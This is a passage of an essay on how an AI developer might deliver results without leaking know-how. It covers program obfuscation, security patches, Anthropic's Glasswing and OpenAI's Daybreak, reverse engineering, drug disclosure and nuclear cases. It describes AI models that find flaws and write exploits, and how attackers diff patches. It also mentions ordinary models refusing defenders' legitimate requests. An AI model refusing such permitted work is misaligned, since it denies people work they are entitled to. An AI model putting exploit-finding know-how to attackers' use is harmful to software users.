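The argument uses two long, random secret numbers, a and b. Program C returns b if its input is a, and returns 0 for every other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. Anyone who holds the code of both, however scrambled, can feed C into D and get 1. Feeding D a program Z that always returns 0 gives 0, so someone with the code can easily tell C from Z. Someone with only black-box access has no code to feed into D, and would have to guess a to notice any difference. Combining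 C and D, with a switch to choose between them, gives a single program that no obfuscator can turn into a black box. The full proof needs additional techniques to let programs of a fixed size take their own code as input.

No customer would want to buy C or D, so useful programs may still be possible to hide. But the theorem shows that a supplier cannot rely on one universal method for hiding programs.

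Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs P and Q have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to efficiently tell their obfuscated versions, O(P) and O(Q), apart. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction whose security follows from well-studied conjectures about hard mathematical problems. A large quantum computer would break one of those conjectures, so the protection might not last.

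This guarantee does not ensure that any particular secret stays hidden. It does hide a trick in a program if an equally long program without the trick gives the same outputs, because nobody can tell which of the two the obfuscated code came from. But the construction treats programs as circuits, whose length also measures how much work they do. If the trick is valuable because it makes the program faster, the version without it will be longer and the guarantee will not apply. The supplier could pad the fast program to the same length, but that would remove the speed advantage.

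The practical obstacle is the amount of computing resources that obfuscated programs need. In 2014, cryptographers published a challenge that used an earlier kind of obfuscation to protect what was essentially a password check. The program took up 25 gigabytes, and Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues broke it in 19 minutes with 21 ordinary computers (*Bad Directions in Cryptographic Hash Functions*, 2015). The construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai has much better foundations, but its overhead is so large that it remains theoretical, and no published implementation comes close to handling ordinary software. For now, a supplier who wants to let people use a program without revealing how it works has to host it.

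### One solution or a supply of solutions

Even perfect obfuscation would hide only how a program works, and some programs are dangerous because of what they do. A payroll program just calculates wages, and someone who took it apart might learn some tax rules that the government already publishes. The drug-design program is a general tool, and anyone who has it can keep producing new molecules without understanding the code.

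People can reuse and adapt software without understanding how it works. Even the developers of a trained AI model struggle to interpret its weights, but anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further for other purposes.

Suppliers can reduce this kind of leakage by delivering a narrower tool. In the malaria example, the developer could keep the drug-design program and deliver one that calculates a safe dose from a patient's age and weight. Clinics treating malaria would lose nothing, but researchers working on other diseases would lose a lot, since they would have to ask the supplier for each new drug. A supplier deciding what to deliver should ask whether the holder could use it to produce valuable results that the supplier has not agreed to provide. A holder could do this with the drug-design program, however well the supplier scrambled its code, but not with the dose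 calculator.

### What a security fix gives away

People can learn something dangerous from even a very narrow piece of software. Suppose the leading developer's AI finds a flaw in a web browser that would let an attacker take over a computer, and writes a patch, a small change that removes the flaw. Users want only the outcome, a safer browser. But anyone with the old and new versions can compare them to find roughly where the flaw was, while everyone who has not yet installed the patch is still exposed.

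Comparing the patched and unpatched versions is easy for open-source software because its code is public. Compiled programs take more work, but by 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues had automatically generated attacks on five Microsoft programs from their patches (*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible*).

Estimates of how quickly attackers now exploit software flaws vary widely. In Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future puts the average time to exploit a flaw at 24 hours, down from 72 hours in 2025. In Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026), an executive at Rapid7, another security firm, claims that the gap between a patch and a working attack has fallen to nearly zero. But the security firm VulnCheck found a median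 of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

The firms probably disagree largely because they count different things. VulnCheck measures the time from the day a flaw receives a public record (a CVE), which may not be the day of the fix, to the first known attack. About 23% of the exploited flaws in its data were under attack on or before the day the record appeared, so those attackers did not learn from the record. All three firms sell security products, but they agree that the time is getting shorter.

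The number of exploited flaws has not yet risen, even though more flaws are being recorded and attacks have become faster. Business Standard reports that the number of recorded flaws was on course to roughly double in 2026, while the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no rise. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, about the same rate as for other flaws.

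Suppliers can limit the leak by controlling when they release information, although attackers can still study the patch itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a policy of normally waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* allows a longer wait when the patch is unusually hard to install or affects very many systems. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that the company has not altered the finding.

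Another option is to protect users before the patch appears. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. During that time, security companies prepared protections before the flaws were disclosed. One of those companies, Wiz, had found the same flaws independently, so not disclosing them would not have been enough to keep them secret. Hosted software largely avoids the problem, because the supplier can repair it for everyone at once and users never have a copy of either version.

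### Project Glasswing

Since April 2026, Anthropic has been trying to spread security fixes without publicly releasing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown flaws and write attacks that exploited them. Anthropic believed no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. It also expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, so it gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing.

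Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations, and in June it extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Partners searched their own software, while Anthropic scanned open-source projects.

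Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Some participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published how severe they were or how many have been fixed. Companies often repair their own products quietly, so outsiders cannot check these totals.

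The open-source work is easier to follow. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of the affected projects and knew of 629 that had been fixed, about 12% of those reported. The share was about 6% in May, when Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

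In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), his count is lower than the dashboard's because he used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. The larger figure seems the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, but neither figure shows how many users have installed the repairs.

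Garrity's complaint about duplicates is stronger. The ledger marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, and he argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. If so, the head start shrinks while reports sit in a queue.

The queue exists because people still have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design and release a repair. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". Some maintainers asked it to slow down, even though a serious flaw took only two weeks to patch on average. Others asked for everything at once, and Anthropic sent them nearly 5,000 unverified reports, which left the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of a batch of 34 reports by November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's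 *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 19 of the 25 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

Repairs went much faster where the same organisation owned the code and received the findings. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, a scanning tool that then ran on a weaker, publicly available model. This suggests that Glasswing's problem lay more in how findings were delivered than in the model. Somebody has to turn a report of a flaw into an installed patch before it is a finished outcome, and Anthropic kept producing reports faster than maintainers could use them. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

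### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's rival program, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on repair. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published in June, argues that vulnerability reports alone protect nobody. For open-source software, OpenAI set up Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. Expert reviewers validate each flaw, remove duplicates, and write and test a patch before they contact the maintainers, who decide whether to accept it.

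The table compares the May and November counts for Glasswing's open-source work with a count for Patch the Planet from Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026).

| Program and date | Projects | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, 22 May | 281 | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 released |
| Glasswing, 2 November | 680 | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 629 released |
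| Patch the Planet, 25 October | 68 | 1,995 findings | 679 written, 466 accepted |

Patch the Planet's accepted fixes equal about 23% of its findings, compared with Glasswing's 12% of reported flaws. The comparison is rough because findings, reports, accepted fixes and released fixes are different things, and the OpenAI program covers a tenth as many projects. Still, the difference is consistent with maintainers finding it easier to accept a tested patch than to act on a report. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that projects had accepted and found that 21 had broken something, usually an ordinary function of the software. None had weakened a security protection, although the firm was assessing its own work.

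Both programs also give outsiders access to the models. OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, after many had complained that ordinary models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Fernholz reports that "thousands" of professionals now take part in Daybreak, and that Justicz got into one of its tiers by uploading a photo of his driving licence, so the program is far from delivering only finished outcomes. Glasswing began with a much smaller group, but its partners could also query Mythos themselves, and in June Anthropic released a version with extra safeguards to the public.

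### Patches without the model

Some products connected to these programs come closer to delivering only finished outcomes. OpenAI lets security companies build its models into their services, so that the companies use the model and their customers get the protection. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, and that the risk is much lower if they can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or an alert. A customer of such a product might get suggested patches but be unable to ask the model for an attack.

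This still requires the supplier to know whose code it is repairing. Claude Security, which began running on Mythos 5 that month, scans code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, but someone who uploaded another organisation's code could use the same list to find where to attack it. This is especially difficult with open-source code, because anyone can download it and many people have a legitimate reason to check it. Sending the patch only to the maintainers would be safer, but it would bring back the queue.

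A follower learns much less from all this than an attacker does. A patch for one flaw does not show how an AI found it among millions of lines of code, and a few thousand patches are probably a poor substitute for access to the model. The announcements still showed that AI could find such flaws, and Anthropic says Glasswing prompted many organisations to search their own software with models already on sale.

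## Physical goods: what a product reveals about how it was made

A rival that obtains a security patch can copy it at no cost, but one that obtains a malaria pill still has to find a way to make more. A buyer can usually study a product's design, which is what the product consists of and how its parts fit together. But the supplier can keep secret much of the production process, which is the sequence of steps, machines and settings that turned raw materials into the product.

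Davison (2022), in *Knowledge Spillovers of Products and Processes*, gives the example of two patents held by Micron, an American maker of computer memory. One covers a memory cell, which Micron sells, and the other covers an apparatus that heats and cools chips during manufacture, which Micron only uses. A competitor can buy the memory and put it under a microscope, but would have to get into one of Micron's plants to examine the apparatus.

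Similarly, a chemist can dissolve the malaria pill, separate its ingredients and work out how the atoms in the drug molecule are arranged, probably within weeks. But the pill does not show which chemical route the supplier used to make the molecule, although traces of leftover chemicals may give hints.

### How soon rivals find out

Keeping a process in the factory only briefly delays rivals from learning about it. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that detailed information about the nature and operation of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. According to Davison, the median was 6 to 12 months for products and 12 to 18 months for processes, so keeping a process in the factory added roughly six months. Learning about a process is easier than making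 it work, so these figures give the earliest point at which copying could begin.

Two large surveys asked research managers how well firms could protect their inventions. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, had 650 managers in 130 lines of business rate each method of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked 1,478 American industrial laboratories what share of their innovations each method had effectively protected.

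| Method of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, 1987 survey (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| Patents against copying, 1987 survey (1 to 7) | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Secrecy, 2000 survey (share of innovations) | 51% | 51% |
| Patents, 2000 survey (share of innovations) | 35% | 23% |

In the first survey, secrecy protected processes better than products. Levin and colleagues point out that firms want to advertise a new product and get it to customers, so they can hardly keep it secret. The second survey does not show this difference, probably because firms hide a product until they launch it and count the head start as successful secrecy. That kind of secrecy would do little for a supplier of malaria pills, because its head start ends with the first shipment.

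The managers in the 1987 survey also estimated how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to affect the market. The typical answer was three years or less in 114 of 129 industries for a major unpatented product, and in 106 for a major unpatented process. In most industries, duplication cost more than half as much as the original research. A few complicated goods, including guided missiles, were very expensive to duplicate even without a patent.

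Both surveys rely on opinion. Davison instead used a computer model, trained on 14,000 patents he had sorted by hand, to classify about a million American patents. He found that later patents cite product patents about 19% more often than they cite process patents. This probably understates the difference, because patents are published and firms don't patent the processes they most want to keep secret. Citations are also a poor sign of learning. In a survey of inventors that Davison discusses, only 38% said they had known of the cited invention before or while they developed their own.

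Companies often learn a rival's process secrets from its people. The managers rated hiring a rival's research staff about as useful for learning a process as taking the product apart (4.02 against 4.07 on the seven-point scale). Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* documented engineers at competing steel mills informally trading process know-how. If AI and robots ran a supplier's factory, it would have few engineers for rivals to hire or talk to, so the older figures may overstate how quickly its processes would leak.

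Reverse engineering is also uncommon among German firms. Kraft and Rammer (2025), in *Reverse Engineering and Innovation*, found that only about 6% use it, mostly under heavy price competition, and that it helps them sell imitations rather than very novel products. After taking a product apart, a firm often still needs to know which production technology will give the required quality. But the German firms had lawful alternatives and only modest gains to make from copying, so a follower trying to match the most capable AI in the world would presumably try harder.

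### Does research travel with imported goods?

Economists have also tried to measure how much countries learn from each other's goods. Coe and Helpman (1995), in *International R&D Spillovers*, studied 22 mostly rich economies from 1971 to 1990. They gave each country a stock of foreign research,

S_f = Σ_j (M_j / M) · S_j,

where S_j is the accumulated research spending of trading partner j, M_j is what the country imports from that partner, and M is its total imports. A country that buys mostly from research-heavy economies therefore gets a large S_f. They then tested whether productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises with S_f. It did, and more strongly in countries that imported more. They estimated that trading partners received about a quarter of the benefits of research in the seven largest economies.

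The estimate is weak evidence that a supplier who ships goods also ships knowledge. *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-Related?* (Keller 1998) replaced the real import shares with random ones and found spillovers that were often as large. The original result may therefore show only that countries do better when the rest of the world does more research, however the knowledge reaches them. Keller's later review, *International Technology Diffusion* (2004), concludes that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries, and that imports are one significant channel. How much of the total comes through imports remains uncertain.

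The other problem, which matters more here, is that productivity data cannot easily distinguish gains from using a better product from gains in knowledge. A factory that imports a better loom becomes more productive even if nobody there learns anything about looms. An outcomes-only supplier hopes to deliver exactly this kind of gain, and would count a gain in knowledge as leakage. Part of what economists call a spillover may therefore be the benefit the supplier intended.

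Other research suggests that producing goods together spreads more knowledge than buying them does. Piermartini and Rubinova (2014) found more robust evidence that knowledge spreads through international supply chains, in which countries make parts for each other's products, than through trade in general. Supply chains also move managers, investment and organisational know-how. WIPO's *Global trends of technological knowledge diffusion* (2026), from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports that technology travels long distances most easily inside ready-to-use goods, while unwritten expertise spreads mainly face to face. A supplier worried about leaking knowledge should therefore prefer to ship complete pills rather than have the recipient's factories press them from imported ingredients.

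### Having the engine without being able to build it

Having a jet engine to study can be of little help in making one. China began importing Russian fighters with AL-31 engines in 1992, which gave its engineers plenty of examples. Yet early versions of the Chinese WS-10 engine were still far inferior to the AL-31, according to Warrior Maven's *China's Air Force Is Powerful, But There Is One Giant Problem*. China did not publicly display its most advanced fighter, the J-20, with Chinese engines until 2021. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, describes China's long effort to manufacture such engines without foreign help as a mixed success.

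The turbine blades are part of the difficulty. They sit in gas hotter than their metal's melting point and survive because manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal with narrow cooling channels inside. An engineer can cut a blade open, measure the channels and analyse the alloy, but the blade does not show how quickly the molten metal cooled, how the maker kept the mould from cracking, or how many blades were thrown away before one came out right.

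Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, make this into a general argument about weapons. In 1906 Britain launched *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete, and within about three years Germany had a comparable ship in service. China has found it much harder to build jet fighters that rival America's, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli think weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They also stress tacit knowledge. In *War on the Rocks*, they quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

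Two rivalries are not much evidence for a general law. The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China is behind the United States in stealth aircraft but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that know-how spreads as a technology matures, but that for stealth it has spread remarkably slowly. Even so, the case supports only a long delay before know-how spreads, not permanent safety.

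Simple products can pose the same difficulty as complicated machines. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) reports that Chinese pen makers long bought the tips of their ballpoint pens from Japan, Germany and Switzerland, whose companies had no reason to explain how they made them. China took five years to develop the right steel and shape it precisely enough, succeeding in 2017. But pen makers had little incentive to try until the government made it a matter of national pride, so some of the delay came from lack of interest rather than lack of skill.

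### A follower with its own AI

All this evidence comes from human engineers. A leading developer worries most about a follower with a strong AI of its own, perhaps only a year behind the leader's. That AI could study a turbine blade by proposing thousands of cooling schedules, simulating the crystal that each would produce and comparing the results with the real blade. It would speed up a firm's own research, which the managers in the 1987 survey rated as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of reverse engineering.

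It could not speed up everything. Suppose copying a product takes T years, a share h of that time goes on thinking, and AI makes the thinking k times faster. If the rest takes as long as before, the new time is

T × (1 − h + h / k).

If copying a product would normally take two years, half of it spent thinking, AI that thinks ten times faster would cut the time to 1.1 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would only cut it to one year, because someone still has to build furnaces, cast blades and run engines until they fail. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a follower with very capable AI and few laboratories might still be unable to copy the product for some time. A follower with robots could shorten the physical work too by running many experiments at once.

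Missing tacit knowledge would therefore probably delay a strong follower for less time than it delayed China, and the delay would be longer for engines than for pills. But this delay may not matter much for the lead in AI, because copying a jet engine doesn't improve the follower's AI. The goods that threaten the lead are those a follower can use to make better AI, whether or not it can copy them.

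### Which goods leak most

What a buyer can learn by studying a good is a separate question from what the buyer can still do if the supplier stops delivering. The table runs from goods that reveal the least about how they were made to those that reveal the most.

| Good | What study reveals | What the buyer can do after deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pills and fuel | Composition, often completely | Nothing, once stocks run out |
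| Hybrid seed | Genes of the plant, less easily those of each parent line | Replant, with a worse and uneven crop |
| Durable products, such as engines | Materials and shapes, little of the process | Keep using them until they wear out |
| Machines that make other machines | Materials and shapes, little of the process | Keep producing goods, and perhaps more machines |

Pills come first, even though they are easy to analyse, because they give the buyer no continuing ability. A follower that can make complex drugs could copy them, but copying a malaria drug would not improve its AI. Fuel is similar, except that it can be used to power a data centre.

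Ordinary seed is awkward to sell because it contains the means to make more of itself. A farmer can plant wheat, save some of the harvest and never buy wheat seed again. Hybrid seed largely prevents this. A seed company breeds two lines of maize until each is uniform, then crosses them to produce vigorous, nearly identical offspring. When those plants breed with each other, their genes reshuffle. At each gene where the two original lines differ, a saved seed has a one-half chance of having the same combination as the hybrid. With 20 such genes inherited independently, the chance of matching at all of them is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Farmers can still replant saved seed, but they get a weaker and less even crop, so most buy new seed every year.

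The protection is biological, and rivals have found ways around it. In the 1990s an American court found that a competitor of the seed company Pioneer had developed its own products from Pioneer's secret parent lines. Khanday, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *A Male-Expressed Rice Embryogenic Trigger Redirected for Asexual Propagation Through Seeds*, altered rice so that some of its seeds were clones of the parent plant. If breeders can do this with other hybrids, farmers could save seed without losing quality. A follower with strong AI might find such workarounds sooner, so any protection of this kind is temporary.

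Durable products give the recipient something that works for years, and most of them, such as bridges and water pumps, don't threaten the lead. Computer chips are an exception, because a follower can train AI on them without knowing how to make them. Robots also need care, because if the AI that controls a robot runs inside it, the supplier has handed over a copy of the software, with all the problems of delivered code. Running the AI on the supplier's machines avoids this, but then the robot stops working when its connection fails.

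### Machines that make machines

The goods that transfer the most capability are machines that make other machines, because their owners can use them for many purposes without knowing how they were built. The owner of a machine tool, for example, can make parts for a tractor or a missile. Like the drug-design program, such a machine lets its owner produce valuable things that the supplier never agreed to provide.

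Axios' *China's 'gale of creative destruction'* (2018) summarises a version of this argument by Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School. Western companies spend years building their experience into sophisticated production tools, then sell them to anyone, because only a large market can repay the investment. Newcomers who buy the tools can follow a recipe instead of practising for years. On this view, the tacit knowledge that makes a jet engine hard to copy no longer does so once it is built into a machine that others can buy. The ballpoint makers were protected from competition partly because they sold tips without selling the equipment to make them.

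Governments already treat chipmaking machines differently from the chips themselves. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A person in China can buy a phone that contains such a chip, but the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell the machines there. Chip makers elsewhere use the machines every day but cannot build one.

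The danger grows if a set of machines can also build copies of itself, because a small delivery can then grow into an industry. If a supplier ships ten automated workshops and every workshop builds another each year, the recipient has 20 after one year and 10,240 after ten. The recipient can switch them from making water pumps to making weapons or data centres at any point.

In practice no machine makes everything it needs, which gives the supplier some control. The workshops might depend on a special bearing or chip that only the supplier can produce, so there could never be more workshops than parts shipped. ASML's customers similarly rely on it for spare parts and maintenance. But a capable follower would work on replacing the special part first, so the supplier would be wiser to ship the pumps and keep the workshops.

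### What a drug maker has to disclose

Even a supplier that ships only pills cannot choose freely what to reveal, because regulators want to know what people will be taking. The required disclosure is mostly about the product, with very little about how it was discovered.

The first disclosure usually comes with the patent. The supplier gets up to 20 years of legal protection and in return must describe the molecule well enough for a skilled chemist to make and use it. The application normally becomes public 18 months after filing, long before the drug reaches patients. It does not have to include the efficient process that the factory later adopts or explain how the inventors thought of the molecule. Companies often describe hundreds of related molecules together, so that competitors cannot immediately tell which one they plan to develop.

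A supplier could skip the patent, but it would give up valuable protection. Among the 18 industries with the most responses in the 1987 survey, drug makers rated product patents highest, at 6.5 out of 7. Levin and colleagues think this is because a court can easily check whether two molecules are identical but has more trouble deciding whether two complicated machines work the same way.

Once a drug reaches trials, American law requires the company to register most trials beyond the first small safety studies on a public website and later to post their results. Competitors learn what disease the drug is for, how much patients take, and eventually how well it works. To win approval, the company must also give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a detailed account of its manufacturing process. The agency inspects factories but keeps trade secrets confidential. The approved label, which is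 public, normally shows the structure of the molecule.

Generic manufacturers later use this public information to make their own versions. They have to show that their pill delivers the same drug to the body in the same way, but they can use their own process to make it. Copying drugs that living cells produce, such as antibodies, is much harder, because small changes in the process can change the product and the original maker does not sell its cells. A supplier worried about copying would find antibodies and many vaccines easier to protect than pills.

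The FDA asks for the least information about AI used to discover drugs, which is the part a leading developer most wants to hide. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, on how to show that an AI model is credible when its results support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft explicitly excluded AI used for drug discovery. The FDA may therefore question a company about the AI it used to select trial patients but not about the AI it used to invent the molecule.

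### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, already works roughly in this way. It uses its own AI to design drugs, both for itself and for pharmaceutical companies such as Eli Lilly and Novartis. The partners receive molecules, and Isomorphic keeps the system that designs them. This arrangement has not yet brought a drug to patients. Demis Hassabis, who runs both companies, had hoped for human trials by the end of 2025 but in January 2026 moved the target to the end of 2026. Approval normally takes years after trials begin.

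What the company publishes about its AI has changed a good deal. In May 2024 it and DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. They explained the method in detail but withheld the code. The explanation was enough for a skilled team to build a similar model. By September, two months before DeepMind released the code to academics, the start-up Chai Discovery had released Chai-1, which it reported to be about as accurate.

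In February 2026, Isomorphic announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 in *The Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine Unlocks a New Frontier Beyond AlphaFold*. The company claimed that the new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. Competitors learned that such accuracy was possible, but this time the accompanying technical report gave them scores and examples, with little that would help them rebuild the system.

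Patents on the medicines will also eventually reveal something about the AI that designed them. Drug patents often list many molecules along with measurements of how strongly each one acts on its target, and public databases such as BindingDB already collect these figures. A competitor could train its own drug-design model on this data, much as a rival can train a language model on another model's answers. One malaria patent would add very little, but patents on hundreds of medicines might together provide a useful training set. The supplier could disclose less only by listing fewer molecules and accepting narrower patents.

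## Services performed directly by the supplier

A supplier that ships malaria pills loses control of them on delivery. If its own teams treat patients in a village, they can watch each person swallow the dose and take the leftover pills away with them. The villagers become healthier, but they have no pills to analyse, no drug-design program and no explanation of the drug. A service gives recipients the result without the tool or the method, just as satellite navigation tells drivers where they are without teaching them to build a satellite.

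Services should therefore reveal less of the supplier's knowledge than explanations, software or goods do. A buyer can take a product apart in private for years, but can study a service only while it is happening or from what it leaves behind. Some services leave a lot of evidence. If the supplier repairs a bridge with a new kind of concrete, the recipient's engineers can drill out a sample and learn about as much as if the recipient had bought the concrete. Curing a patient leaves less evidence, and most of it soon disappears.

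### What still gets out

News of a success gets out however carefully the supplier works, and it helps rivals most when they would otherwise have given up. In 1950, American physicists calculated that the hydrogen bomb design they had pursued since the war would fail. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, quote a declassified history by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Bethe wrote that the calculations "would have led nearly every scientist to give up." Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a very different design in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952, in an explosion code-named Mike. After the test, physicists in any other country who had reached the same dead end knew that a workable design existed. A follower that had abandoned its own search for a malaria drug would likewise learn from a successful campaign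 that the problem could be solved.

Outsiders can also measure the traces a service leaves. A follower could test a treated villager's blood for the drug or its breakdown products, so watching patients swallow their pills makes it harder, but not impossible, for a chemist to identify the drug. An AI that works inside a client's computers leaves traces too. If it reorganises a hospital's appointments, the hospital's engineers can read the log of every change, though the log won't show how the AI arrived at the new arrangement.

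Local staff learn by taking part. The treatment teams would probably need drivers, interpreters and nurses who know the villages. A nurse who spends a season with a team learns how it chooses whom to test, what dose it gives a child and which side effects are worrying. That nurse could later help run a rival campaign with copied pills, but would not know how the AI found the molecule.

### Did fallout reveal the hydrogen bomb?

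In the most careful argument about what others can learn from traces, Hirsch and Mathews suggest that radioactive fallout from the Mike test may have given the Soviet Union the central idea of the American design. Klaus Fuchs, the spy whom many people blamed, had left Los Alamos years before Teller and Ulam had that idea, and the design he knew about did not work. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the government science adviser Vannevar Bush had urged delaying the test, partly because they expected Soviet scientists to learn from it. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have worked out the key feature from the debris. He also thought such a group would have needed about three years, which was the time between Mike and the Soviet bomb of 1955.

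Weapons scientists can learn from fallout which materials a bomb contained and what kinds of nuclear reaction took place, according to History News Network. The Nuclear Museum recounts that after a Soviet test in 1953, an American panel led by Bethe examined the debris and concluded that the device was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, because fusion had supplied no more than 20% of its power.

It is harder to show that Soviet scientists learned the design this way. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reports that Carson Mark, who took over from Bethe at Los Alamos, doubted that anyone could have deduced it from the debris. Teller and others believed the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov was clever enough to have invented the bomb from scratch. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991) proposes that the clue Hirsch and Mathews relied on would not have been enough by itself. According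 to Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009), a later book blamed another spy at Los Alamos, and historians called its case sketchy but worth investigating.

The three-year gap could mean that Soviet scientists analyzed the debris, but it could also mean that they received stolen plans, or that they knew a solution existed and looked for it. Britain is the better example. Hirsch and Mathews found that British scientists learned the key to the design from 1955 Soviet test debris that the United States had given them.

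Even on that account, the scientists who learned from the debris were experts already working on the same problem. Most countries could have collected the dust and learned nothing useful. A supplier worried about malicious amateurs can therefore largely ignore subtle traces of its work. Followers are more dangerous observers because they may need only one clue.

### The Akkuyu nuclear plant

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is building Turkey's first nuclear power plant at Akkuyu, on the Mediterranean coast. Under a 2010 agreement, Rosatom builds, owns and operates the plant and sells the electricity, so Turkey gets the power without owning a reactor. *Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant Commissioning to Begin in December* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, calls it the first nuclear project in the world to use this model.

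The four reactors should eventually produce about 35 billion kilowatt-hours a year, nearly 10% of the electricity Turkey uses, according to Calea Europeană's *Prima centrală nucleară a Turciei, construită de Rusia, se apropie de operaționalizare*. As of November 2026, they had produced none. Rosatom hoped to load fuel into the first reactor in December and deliver electricity in January or February. Azernews' *Akkuyu NPP nears first electricity as Türkiye prepares to load nuclear fuel* estimates that if fuel is loaded in December, the first electricity might not come until March, with commercial operation later in 2027.

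Turkey has already learned things it would not have learned by importing electricity. About half of the 23,000 workers on the site are Turkish, and the finished plant should have around 4,500 permanent employees. Rosatom has also trained Turkish students at Russian universities to work as nuclear engineers. Regulators learn too, because inspectors must know a fair amount about how a reactor works to judge whether it is safe. Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu eyes first nuclear power by year-end* describes a five-day rehearsal in June, in which workers loaded 163 dummy fuel assemblies while Turkey's Nuclear Regulatory Authority supervised.

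Rosatom has had to let in other outsiders as well. World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026) reports that 17 experts from six countries spent more than two weeks at the plant on a safety review for the World Association of Nuclear Operators. They read operating documents, watched the staff at work and walked through the buildings. Some came from China and the United States, whose companies sell reactors of their own. Ownership gives Rosatom a lot of control over who sees the plant, but a dangerous service needs inspectors, and they learn about the plant by inspecting it.

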